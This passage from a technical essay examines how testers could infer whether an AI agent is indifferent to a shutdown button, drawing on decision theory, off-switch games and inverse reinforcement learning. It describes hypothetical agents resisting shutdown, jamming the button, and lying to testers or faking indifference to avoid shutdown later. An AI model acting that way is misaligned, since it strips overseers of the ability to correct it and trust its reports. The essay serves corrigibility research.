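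Shutdown makes the method harder to apply. If nothing matters to the agent after a press, the first row of the table is all zeros. The tester can still make a press attractive by attaching a large penalty to "not pressed", but then sees only that the second row halves. This result fits press chances of 0.2 and 0.6, 0 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.8. The prize has to be something the agent cares about even if it happens after shutdown, such as another system's progress on the agent's project.

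Drèze's model also requires that the agent care about its hidden actions only for their effects, which excludes an agent that dislikes tampering itself. Edi Karni's model in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* includes actions in the choices that the observer sees. The observer can use those choices to identify bets that have the same utility in every state, and so find a unique probability for each event given each action. This model suits a test in which the agent would have to edit a shutdown script, since the tester can log the edit, but it is less suited to an agent that might talk its operator out of pressing the button.

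Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that influence over the states is not enough in general. The counterexample has three states, two of which are equally likely whatever the agent does. For example, suppose the day shift or the night shift may press the button. The agent can change the chance of a press, but only by the same amount for both shifts.

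| | Day shift presses | Night shift presses | Nobody presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Its value for a dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other agent's probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Its value for a dollar | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |

The products are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for both agents, and they stay equal if both agents raise or lower the two chances of a press in proportion. The agents therefore make the same choices, even though each can influence the probability of every state. This refutes a remark by Dreze and Rustichini that such influence is enough for full identification. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because the set of probabilities here isn't full-dimensional.

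Baccelli also objects that the method finds the wrong beliefs. It shows how likely the agent thinks each state is, given what the agent would do to affect it, whereas someone consulting an expert wants an opinion that doesn't depend on the expert's own efforts. This is a problem for Mrs. Smith, but less of one for someone testing a shutdown button, who needs to know how much influence the agent thinks it has.

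### What never resisting leaves open

If an agent won't give up any amount, however small, to resist, dD must be zero or negative. (A real test can show only that dD is no greater than the smallest amount tested.) The agent may have no preference for continuing, may think resistance is futile, or may want to be shut down. A tester can narrow this down by giving the agent a chance to cause a press. In the next table, each agent that thinks it can cause a press expects to raise the chance of a press by 0.5. The payment of 1 is in something the agent values equally in both states.

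| Agent | D | Resists at a cost of 1? | Pays 1 to cause a press? | Causes a press if paid 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Thinks resistance is futile, but could cause a press | 10 | No | No | No |
| Prefers shutdown | −10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks it cannot affect the button at all | 10 | No | No | Yes |

An agent that prefers shutdown reveals itself by paying to cause a press. An agent that thinks resistance is futile reveals itself by refusing payment for a press, which would leave it worse off by 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that believes the button can't be rigged still looks indifferent. Drèze's coin toss could distinguish it from the indifferent agent if the prize kept its value after a shutdown, because only the indifferent agent would pay for an early toss.

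The table also shows why exact indifference may not be what an operator wants. An indifferent agent will act to cause or prevent a button press for any gain, however small, as Holtman's simulated agent did for 1% more production. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) suggests that the gain could be as trivial as a new use for the button's parts. Such an agent would still pass every test in which resisting would lower its utility.

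### Agents that treat a press as information

Some agents would accept shutdown because a button press gives them information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants what its user wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the user decide whether to switch it off. If the user always makes the right decision, a press means the plan was bad, so waiting served the robot's goal better than acting at once would have.

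Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the user, and switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a user who never errs | Wait for a user who errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational user is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. A robot that is certain will wait only for a user who never errs. With the fallible user in the table, the robot stops waiting once it is more than 90% confident, because it then trusts its own judgment more than the user's.

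In the simple model, a press changes D. At a confidence of 0.7, the robot would conclude from a press that carrying on is worth −5.9 on average. At 0.95, it would suspect the press was a mistake and still value carrying on at 3.6. With the same goal, the robot accepts shutdown in the first case and has a motive to resist in the second. A tester who watched it defer on unfamiliar tasks could easily be wrong about what it would do on familiar ones.

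Random presses would help distinguish this robot from an indifferent agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare them to lightning, which carries no information about whether the plan is good. At a confidence of 0.7, the robot values its plan at 4 even after a random press, so it would give up some utility to prevent one, while an indifferent agent would not. A tester should use both human and random presses, because random presses alone would lead the tester to reject a robot that defers to people for good reasons.

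Designers can't guarantee deference just by keeping the robot unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of such an alternative as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a user whose decisions are informative enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, for several models of a fallible user, that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but not that it is sufficient.

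Even when the user is rational, an agent may not always defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version is running. In the best joint strategy, the assistant doesn't always ask. If it asks only about one kind of code, for instance, the user can infer from the question which kind it has. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that uncertainty about human preferences might not lead an agent to defer if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

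The more serious worry is that the robot may be wrong about what people could want. In one of Carey's examples, there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot read a loss as a gain. In half of those cases the error doesn't matter, but in the other half the robot ignores an instruction to shut down and the user loses 50. This 5% chance of losing 50 is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 the user could gain at best. A hard-coded shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, until the robot finds a way to avoid the state in which the user can give the command. Shutdown matters most when something has gone wrong with the agent, but an error of this kind can remove the agent's reason to defer.

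### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks when a preference about the button leads to action, without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It believes that trying to prevent a press makes one less likely and that trying to cause a press makes one more likely. In the first theorem, neither attempt has any other effect, so the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. This corresponds to the simple model with c = 0, where any preference is enough to make the agent act.

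The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it will do next and takes this into account.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a better chance of the prospect it likes more.

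Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one. Together, these assumptions let a tester infer that an agent has no preference about whether the button is pressed if it believes it could affect the button without giving anything up and still leaves it alone. But the tester has to establish separately that the agent believes this, because Thornley assumes it. The inference also fails for an agent that sometimes acts at random, since it might leave the button alone by accident.

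The second theorem suggests that such a lack of preference will be rare. It covers agents without preferential gaps whose preferences are transitive and don't depend on the options available. If such an agent is indifferent between two prospects, then anything better than one is also better than the other. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts in a run of either length. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. A test using one of those pairs would show indifference, but adding one fact to the long run would give the agent a motive to resist. Thornley is exploring agents with preferential gaps as a way to avoid this problem.

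The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to resist shutdown. It keeps the second theorem's conditions and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown occurs. The agent must also be somewhat patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and spending tomorrow finding nothing. Then it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tonight. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful. However, the theorem compares only outcomes that are certain. If the agent maximizes the expected number of facts and thinks resistance has only a 40% chance of preventing shutdown, resisting yields 0.4 × 101 = 40.4 expected facts, so it takes the 50 facts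 today instead.

One might train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, which would break the third condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and block the button in some way that nobody anticipated. Or its dislike may be too weak. If the dislike is worth 60 units, an agent with d = 0.5 and D = 100 won't resist, because resisting would gain it only 50. If an unusual opportunity raises D to 200, resisting would gain it 100, so it will resist even if it has to give up as much as 40 units to do so.

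### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad accepts the first theorem as mathematics but argues that it leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, so it picks it up, but it drops it when told to. The dog generally prefers to eat what it finds, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so, and only this second preference matters for whether it obeys.

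A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. It may be evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as with the agent that raised its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%. Or the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent might see nothing wrong with touching the button before a request, but object to preventing a press afterwards. It would then no longer meet Thornley's third condition. Thorstad argues that Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to tampering matter only if agents would otherwise ignore urgent requests, and that nobody has shown they would. An agent could fail to do everything people want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it not to.

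This weakens the case for expecting resistance, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. An agent that meets the six conditions and still prefers to continue after the request will try to prevent the press. Thorstad's two reasons for complying also lead to different behavior later on. Suppose two agents value continuing at 10, and each can reduce the chance of shutdown from 1 to 0.5 by giving up 1 unit of utility. Without a request, both would resist, because they would gain 0.5 × 10 = 5 and lose only 1. After a request, the first agent decides that continuing is worth only 1, so resisting would gain it 0.5, less than it would lose. The second still values continuing at 10 but values respecting the request at 6, so by resisting it would gain 5 and lose 1 + 6 = 7. Both comply. If the operator then explains that the shutdown is for routine maintenance and the work was going well, the first agent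 values continuing at 10 again and resists, while the second still complies. If instead the second agent's work becomes ten times as valuable, it resists too, because it would gain 0.5 × 100 = 50 and still lose only 7.

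## Elicitation theorems: what further questions could separate belief from value

Ordinary bets on a shutdown button reveal only the product of each state's probability and its utility scale. A tester who learned the ratio of the scales another way could divide it out to find the probabilities. Economists have proposed several kinds of extra question that would make this possible, but most of them don't determine the utility levels, and an agent's indifference to shutdown depends on those levels.

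### Announcing the probability of a press

Suppose an agent believes the button will be pressed with probability 0.2, and it values a unit of reward half as much if the button is pressed as if it isn't. It weights units of reward in the two states in the ratio 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.8 × 1, or 1 to 8. The operators then announce that a random draw will decide whether the button is pressed, with probability 0.5. If the agent believes them, the ratio becomes 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.5 × 1, or 1 to 2. Because both states are now equally likely, this ratio is the relative value the agent places on a unit of reward in each state. Dividing 1/8 by 1/2 gives the agent's original odds of a press, 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2.

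Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a theorem based on this idea in 1983. It uses the agent's ordinary choices and its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution that the observer picks. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, explains that an observer who knows these preferences can recover the agent's own probabilities uniquely, and adapts the result to other kinds of outcome. For a shutdown button, operators can make the hypothetical real by installing a device that presses it half the time. The agent can also commit to its choices before it hears the probability. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a football fan who decides to watch a game on television unless the forecast puts the chance of rain below 10%.

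An agent that doubts the announcement will mislead the tester. Suppose its original belief is 0.2 and it settles halfway between that and the announced probability. When the operators announce 0.5, it believes 0.35, and the tester calculates an original belief of 0.32. When they announce 0.8, it believes 0.5, and the tester calculates 0.5. The tester's estimate therefore depends on the announced probability. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) identifies this kind of dependence as a weakness of the 1983 theorem, which relies on an arbitrary auxiliary distribution and so doesn't guarantee a unique probability.

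They found that Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does guarantee one. It covers preferences under every distribution and requires a single utility function to fit them all, and no such function would fit the half-believing agent's preferences. A tester can apply the same idea by announcing several probabilities and checking that the answers agree.

Getting the same answer each time doesn't make it correct. Suppose another agent halves the odds of a press in every announcement, treating 1 to 1 as 1 to 2 and 4 to 1 as 2 to 1. The tester will calculate an original belief of 1/3 every time, but the true figure is 0.2. Karni and Mongin also point out that even when an agent's preferences are state-independent, the probabilities from the earlier system may differ from those that Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives.

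None of these announcements reveals a level, because all the options on offer leave the chance of a press the same.

### Comparing a press with no press

Karni and Schmeidler's system can recover utility levels because it includes choices between options that give the same state different probabilities. The agent ranks lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, such as "watching the game in the stadium in the rain" and "watching at home in sunshine". The theorem fixes the agent's utilities up to one common scale and one common constant. Adding a constant to the utilities in the rainy state alone would change some rankings.

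A tester could let the agent choose between two random devices that press its shutdown button, one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and its utility after a press is constant. The tester offers a bonus for choosing the second device, which the agent receives only if the button stays unpressed. If a press is worth 10 to the agent, any positive bonus is enough. If a press is worth −100, the bonus must be more than 110, because at 110 both devices have an expected utility of −12, which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 for the first and 0.4 × (10 + 110) − 0.6 × 100 for the second. The size of the bonus needed therefore distinguishes these two agents, which bets on the button could not do.

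This question reveals how the agent values a press but not how likely it thought one was before the tester brought in the devices. Karni and Schmeidler show that if an agent values all outcomes in a state alike, even hypothetically, any probability below 1 for that state fits its choices. Their method does separate two kinds of null state. The political expert for whom money would be worthless after a candidate's victory would not care about money in a hypothetical victory either, so the method cannot recover the expert's probability of 0.9. The colleague who is certain that the candidate will lose would still prefer more money to less if asked to suppose a victory, so the theorem implies that her probability of a victory is zero.

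Similar methods differ in which comparisons they require. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane let the agent compare lotteries in different states, as Tsakas explains, while Fishburn's 1973 theory lets it compare acts that depend on different events. Fishburn's theory doesn't allow every outcome in one event to be better than every outcome in another. Karni and Schmeidler objected that this restriction rules out life insurance. It would also rule out an agent that prefers any outcome without a press to any outcome with one.

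Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to picture someone choosing between rain and sunshine. They reply that people do make choices that change the probabilities of states, as when a traveler cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. The choice between devices is of this kind because it gives the agent some influence over its own shutdown. A tester who wants real answers about levels is therefore in the situation Drèze studied, except that the tester can set the probabilities and the agent doesn't need a hidden way to affect the button.

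### Evidence that arrives with a known frequency

The two husbands who bet alike both before and after a scan should still give different probabilities to a good result. A good result has probability 0.8 if the operation will succeed and 0.2 if it will fail. The first husband, who began with a probability of 1/2 that the operation will succeed, therefore expects a good result with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The second, who began with 2/3, expects one with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who knew which of these probabilities a husband held could tell which of the two he was.

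The economist Jay Lu uses information in a related way in a 2019 paper. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* describes Lu's data as two sets of random choices, one from before the agent updates its beliefs and one from after. "Random" here means that the same agent chooses differently on different occasions, for instance because it has received different evidence. Tsakas's *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) describes the method as promising but notes that it may need a lot of data, since the observer must estimate how often the agent makes each choice.

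An AI system could face the same situation many times, which would make the data easier to collect. A monitor might report each day that a press is likely or unlikely, and the tester would record the agent's bets after each report. But to use the frequency of the reports, the tester has to assume that the agent expects that frequency. If 60% of scans actually came back good, a tester who made this assumption would mistake the first husband for the second.

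Drèze returned to the subject in 2018 with information whose probabilities come from an outside source such as a weather office. A sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores faces three states: no storm, a storm with minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast. Tomorrow's forecast will change the probability of a storm, and taking on extra crew will change how likely a storm is to break the mast. Neither alone separates the sailor's probabilities from his scales, but together they do, because they shift the probabilities in enough independent ways. With only two button states, a single forecast with two possible results can be enough.

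Drèze also states that such observations fix the levels of utility up to a common constant. Bets alone can't fix them, since a forecast tells the sailor more about the storm but doesn't let him change its path.

### Very large stakes and hidden payments

Jean-Yves Jaffray and Edi Karni proposed two mechanisms in 1999 for people whose circumstances differ between states in ways the observer can't see. According to Tsakas, the first assumes that utility is bounded and makes the stakes very large. Suppose an agent thinks a press and no press are equally likely, and values a prize of x units at x/(x + 10) without a press and x/(x + 100) after one. A prize of 10 is worth 0.5 without a press and 0.09 after one, so an observer who ignored this difference would put the probability of a press at 0.15. With a prize of 10,000, the values are 0.999 and 0.990, and the observer's estimate rises to 0.498.

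The estimate approaches 0.5 only because both values approach the same limit. If the agent could never gain more than 0.2 from a prize after a press, the estimate would approach 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, however large the stakes became. The method also requires the tester to pay out enormous prizes or rely on hypothetical ones, and it fails at any stake for an agent that has no use for prizes after a press.

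Their second mechanism covers people who receive an unknown payment in one of the states. It first finds the size of the payment and then elicits beliefs in the usual way. The shape of utility within a state can provide evidence of such a payment. Someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth would accept $25 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing if they had no other money, but would require about $46 if they already had $125. An AI system might have a hidden payment if a successor would continue its project after a shutdown. But as Tsakas objects, most people's feelings about a state are not a payment, and the same could be true of an agent's attitude to shutdown.

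One can always obtain a single probability by adopting a convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) suggest treating a small gain from the person's current wealth as equally valuable in every state. The resulting probabilities are useful in finance because they preserve Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will buy some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds that of a safe one. But they change when the investor's wealth changes, and Karni and Schmeidler say the probabilities need not represent the investor's beliefs.

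### The proxy method

Tsakas avoids the problem by asking about something else. A man is paralyzed by an illness, and his wife would enjoy money much more if he recovered. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery.

Now suppose the man enters a drug trial that gives him either the drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. His wife knows these chances but not which one he got. Tsakas calls the treatment a *proxy*. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't, then rewards her for the accuracy of the answer that matches the outcome. A dollar may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but given that he has recovered, it is worth the same whether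 he took the drug or the placebo, so the scale cancels out of each answer.

Suppose she answers 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. Let r be the probability she gives to recovery before she knows which treatment he received. Her answers have to average out to the known 50%:

0.2 × r + 0.6 × (1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25.

The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Given the placebo, his chance of recovery is therefore 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A placebo doesn't change his chance of recovery, so 0.1 is also the probability she assigned to it before anyone mentioned the trial. Together with her insurance choice, this implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

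The calculation depends on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.
- The placebo leaves her original belief as it was.
- She accepts the 50% figure.
- Her two answers differ, which means she must think the drug has some effect.

The wife's choices can test the last condition if the first one holds. They can sometimes refute the other conditions but, as Tsakas points out, can never confirm them. This approach improves on Savage's because the observer chooses the proxy. The observer can reasonably assume that the wife has no separate stake in a harmless pill, whereas it would be absurd to assume that she has no stake in her husband's recovery.

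Tsakas's theorem leaves a separate constant free in each state, so the proxy method doesn't recover utility levels. Tsakas nevertheless calls the scale of a state its utility, and infers from the factor of 81 that the wife prefers her husband to recover. This inference is unsafe because, if she needed money for nursing care, a dollar might be worth more to her if he stayed paralyzed, even though she would still want him to recover.

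### A proxy for the shutdown button

Another of Tsakas's examples concerns passengers who travel without a ticket. To find out how likely they think an inspection is, the train company could decide at random whether to double the number of inspectors. Operators could similarly randomize the number of people who review an agent's work. Suppose the usual reviewer may press the button, and a fair coin decides whether a second reviewer joins. The agent knows about the coin but doesn't see how it lands.

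Suppose the agent thinks a press has probability 0.2 with the usual reviewer alone and 0.6 with both reviewers. Each arrangement has probability 0.5, so the overall probability of a press is 0.4. If there is a press, the chance that the usual reviewer was working alone is 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.25. If there isn't, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.67. A tester who hears these two answers can repeat the wife's calculation and recover the 0.2.

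The next table shows what happens when an agent breaks one of the assumptions. All four agents believe that the probability of a press is 0.2 with the usual reviewer alone and 0.6 with both reviewers.

| Agent | Chance of a lone reviewer, given a press | Given no press | Belief the tester recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every condition | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Thinks the coin favors a lone reviewer, 60 to 40 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
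| Values rewards 1.5 times as much when a second reviewer is there | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Learns too little from evidence | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Doubt about the coin doubles the estimate. The tester might notice a stronger doubt. An agent that thought the coin favored a lone reviewer by 80 to 20 would answer 0.57 and 0.89, and no weighted average of those numbers equals 0.5. The third agent cares about the proxy itself, perhaps because it likes an audience. Tsakas gives the example of a mathematics student who would rather have faced well-trained opponents whether she won or lost, and recommends a different proxy for her.

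The last agent takes the square root of the odds that the evidence supports, so 3 to 1 becomes about 1.7 to 1. Tsakas suggests measuring such habits on separate tasks with known probabilities, such as guessing which urn a ball came from, and then correcting the answers. A tester would need to check that a correction measured on urns also works for questions about shutdown.

Operators who can't vary the number of reviewers could send the agent a message of uncertain reliability. For example, they might say that someone has predicted a press today, and that this person is either a good forecaster or guessing at random. Suppose they add that half of all sources are forecasters who are right 80% of the time and the other half are guessing. An agent that gave a press a probability of 0.2 would conclude that a source predicting a press has only a 39% chance of being a forecaster, because forecasters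 would predict a press less often than guessers. The tester doesn't know the agent's probability of 0.2, so can't calculate the 39%. Tsakas's solution is to fix the proportion of forecasters among sources that made this particular prediction.

The proxy method can't separate indifference from disbelief in the case Armstrong and O'Rourke studied. Their indifferent agent receives the same reward after a press whatever it does, so it has no reason to answer carefully when asked what happened if there was a press. The tester therefore has only the 0.67, which is consistent with any original belief below 1.

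### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

All of these remedies require more than ordinary bets. Ordinary bets are enough for some agents, because those agents don't use a single probability for every bet. A cautious agent might think that the chance of a press is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, and judge each option by the probability in that range that gives it the lowest expected utility. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*.

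Suppose such an agent values y units without a press at y, and x units after a press at 0.5x − 20. If an option would leave it worse off after a press than without one, it uses 0.4 as the probability of a press. An extra unit after a press is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and an extra unit without one is worth 0.6, a ratio of 1 to 3. If the option would leave it better off after a press, it uses a probability of 0.1, and the ratio is 0.05 to 0.9, or 1 to 18.

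An observer can see where the two states are equally good because the ratio jumps there. It jumps at 40 units after a press and none without, and again at 60 units after a press and 10 without. An extra 20 units after a press therefore match an extra 10 without one, so the scales are in the ratio 1 to 2. The first point also shows that the agent needs 40 units after a press to be as well off as with nothing and no press, so the difference in level is 40 × 1/2 = 20. Dividing the two ratios by 1/2 gives odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, or probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1.

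Mononen proves a general version for dual-self expected utility, a large family of decision rules that includes this one. If the agent's uncertainty is "full-dimensional", ordinary choices identify the range of probabilities, the scales and the levels. With two states, "full-dimensional" means only that the range has some width. In a still larger family, the agent also adds a penalty that depends on the probability it is considering. An observer may be unable to distinguish part of this penalty from a difference in level, so choices identify only the probabilities and the scales.

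Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, makes a similar argument against the view that only an agent with influence over the states can reveal its beliefs. An observer who substitutes one probability for another has to rescale utility to compensate. If the agent uses different probabilities for different acts, the rescaling usually has to differ between acts as well. Baccelli rules this out by assuming that utility never depends on the act, which also excludes agents like the superstitious fan who enjoyed her winnings more when they came from betting on her own team. Baccelli doesn't think the result solves the general problem of reading beliefs from choices. The recovered range of probabilities may mix what the agent believes with how cautious it is, and the beliefs of expected-utility maximizers, whom many consider the model of rationality, remain as hard to identify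 as before.

Mononen argues that Baccelli's identification result and Drèze's earlier theorems about agents that influence the state are incorrect as stated. In Drèze's case, several sets of probabilities can fit the same choices, because an observer can add probabilities that the agent would never use. Mononen's theorems avoid this by taking the smallest set that fits. The earlier calculation for an agent that could set the chance of a press at 0.2 or 0.6 still works, because the agent uses each setting for some prizes.

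This method is of little use in a typical shutdown test. The designs of Soares and colleagues, Holtman and others all maximize expected utility. A tester who announces the exact probability of a press would also remove the uncertainty that the method needs. And if no prize on offer could make up for a press, the agent would use the figure 0.4 for every option, and its choices would be identical to those of an expected-utility maximizer with a single belief. Belief and value would be just as hard to separate in an agent that values all outcomes after a press alike.

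### Agents that answer strategically

Each of these theorems assumes that the respondent cares only about the outcomes on offer. An AI system might also care about what the tester will do with its answers. For example, an agent that gives up nothing for a safe stop because it doesn't mind an unsafe one would look better if it seemed not to expect the button to be pressed. In the test with two reviewers, it could create this impression by answering 0 instead of 0.25 to the first question and answering the second truthfully. The tester would then infer a belief of 0.

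The agent loses little by lying. Under the scoring rule that Mr. Smith faced, with a top prize of 1 unit, an answer that is wrong by 0.25 reduces the expected prize by 0.25² = 0.0625 if there is a press. The agent gives a press a probability of 0.4, so its overall expected loss is 0.025. It will lie if it values the tester's approval more than that. A top prize of 1,000 units would raise the expected loss to 25, which may still be too little to deter it. The agent loses nothing by lying about purely hypothetical choices.

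The choice between two devices is harder to fake. An agent that values its work at 10 and a press at −100 could pretend to be indifferent by accepting the device with the higher chance of a press for a tiny bonus. But this would give it an extra 0.4 chance of losing 110 units, an expected loss of 44. A tester could increase this loss by widening the gap between the two devices' chances of a press. However, if passing the test would let the agent avoid shutdown for a long time afterwards, that could easily be worth more than 44 units to it, and it would accept the loss.

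## Reward-learning theorems: inferring corrigible preferences from demonstrations

Developers face the same problem as a tester when they infer a reward function from people's behavior around a shutdown button and then train an agent to maximize it. They can't tell from demonstrations in one environment how much the demonstrator prefers continuing to work over being shut down. They can tell even less if the demonstrator may be wrong about what the button does.

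### A demonstrator with a shutdown button

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the demonstrator's situation as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the environment is in some condition s, and the demonstrator takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new condition s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), which depends only on s and a. A reward n steps away counts βⁿ times as much as one now, where β is a *discount factor* below 1. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

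Let V(s) be the value of being in condition s. The value of taking action a there is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′).

Demonstrators sometimes take the worse action, so in a common model they choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q. If π(a|s) is how often they choose a in state s, then ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so a learner can work out differences in Q from these frequencies. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that no such data can distinguish between two explanations of this noise. The demonstrator may be responding to small payoffs the learner can't see, or it may like to vary its behavior.

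Suppose a demonstrator is either working or shut down. While working, it can leave the shutdown button alone, which leads to shutdown with probability 0.5, or jam it, which guarantees another step of work. Shutdown is permanent. The demonstrator leaves the button alone 95% of the time.

### Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well

One reward function that fits gives 0.95 for leaving the button alone, −2 for jamming it, and 1 for each step spent shut down. Running and being shut down are then both worth 10. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.95 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.95, and jamming it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The difference of 2.95 gives odds of about 19 to 1 in favor of leaving the button alone, or a probability of about 95%.

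Many other reward functions fit just as well. Pick any function h of the condition and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′|s, a) · h(s′) − h(s).

This is called *reward shaping*. It lowers the value of every action in condition s by the same amount, h(s), so the demonstrator's choices stay the same. In the next table, h is 0 during work and varies only at shutdown.

| | h = 0 at shutdown | h = 100 | h = −100 |
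|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for leaving the button alone | 0.95 | 45.95 | −44.05 |
| Reward for jamming it | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Reward for each step spent shut down | 1 | −9 | 11 |
| Value of being shut down | 10 | −90 | 110 |
| Value of leaving the button alone | 9.95 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

With h = 100, the demonstrator strongly prefers not to be shut down but gets a large reward for leaving the button alone. With h = −100, it strongly wants to be shut down but dislikes leaving the button alone. The two effects cancel as they would under a corrective reward, although nobody designed them to.

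*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any choice of values V, exactly one reward function fits the demonstrations. That leaves one free number for each condition, so there are two in the example. One is a constant added to every reward, which changes no choices. The other is the difference in value between working and being shut down. Bets also do not determine this kind of difference in level.

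Some learning algorithms return the same answer about shutdown for every demonstrator. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward equal to ln π(a|s) always fits perfectly. In the example, this gives about −0.05 for leaving the button alone, −3 for jamming it and 0 for being shut down. These are the rewards in the first column minus 1, so they imply indifference between working and being shut down, and would do so even if the demonstrator dreaded shutdown. Cao and colleagues note that many popular methods make a similar choice by tacitly assuming that the demonstrator cares only about the present step.

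Economists often resolve this by assuming they know the reward of one action in each condition. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, whose price was known. In a study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, it was giving up on the story, with an assumed payoff of zero. Kang calls such an assumption a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can still fit all the data. Their warning applies here because assuming that each step spent shut down is worth 0 means assuming that shutdown as a whole is worth 0, and the demonstrations were supposed to reveal that value.

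Another common restriction is that rewards depend only on the condition and not on the action. Jamming the button then carries no penalty of its own, so a demonstrator that leaves the button alone must prefer being shut down. The 19-to-1 odds imply that shutdown is worth 2.94/(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 6.5 more than working. This answer is unique, but it is wrong if the demonstrator leaves the button alone only because it finds jamming a nuisance.

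### When the demonstrator may be wrong about the button

So far the learner has known what the demonstrator believes. Economists usually ensure this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much larger.

Rearranging the equation for Q gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β · Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′).

Kang uses this formula to find the reward when p is known. But for given values of Q and V, the formula produces a reward function for *any* p. A demonstrator who believed p and had that reward function would have the same Q and V, and so would behave identically. With ten conditions and three actions, the demonstrations supply 20 independent frequencies, while the learner must infer 30 rewards and 270 believed probabilities.

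In the example, the learner can't tell a demonstrator who accepts shutdown from one who thinks it won't happen:

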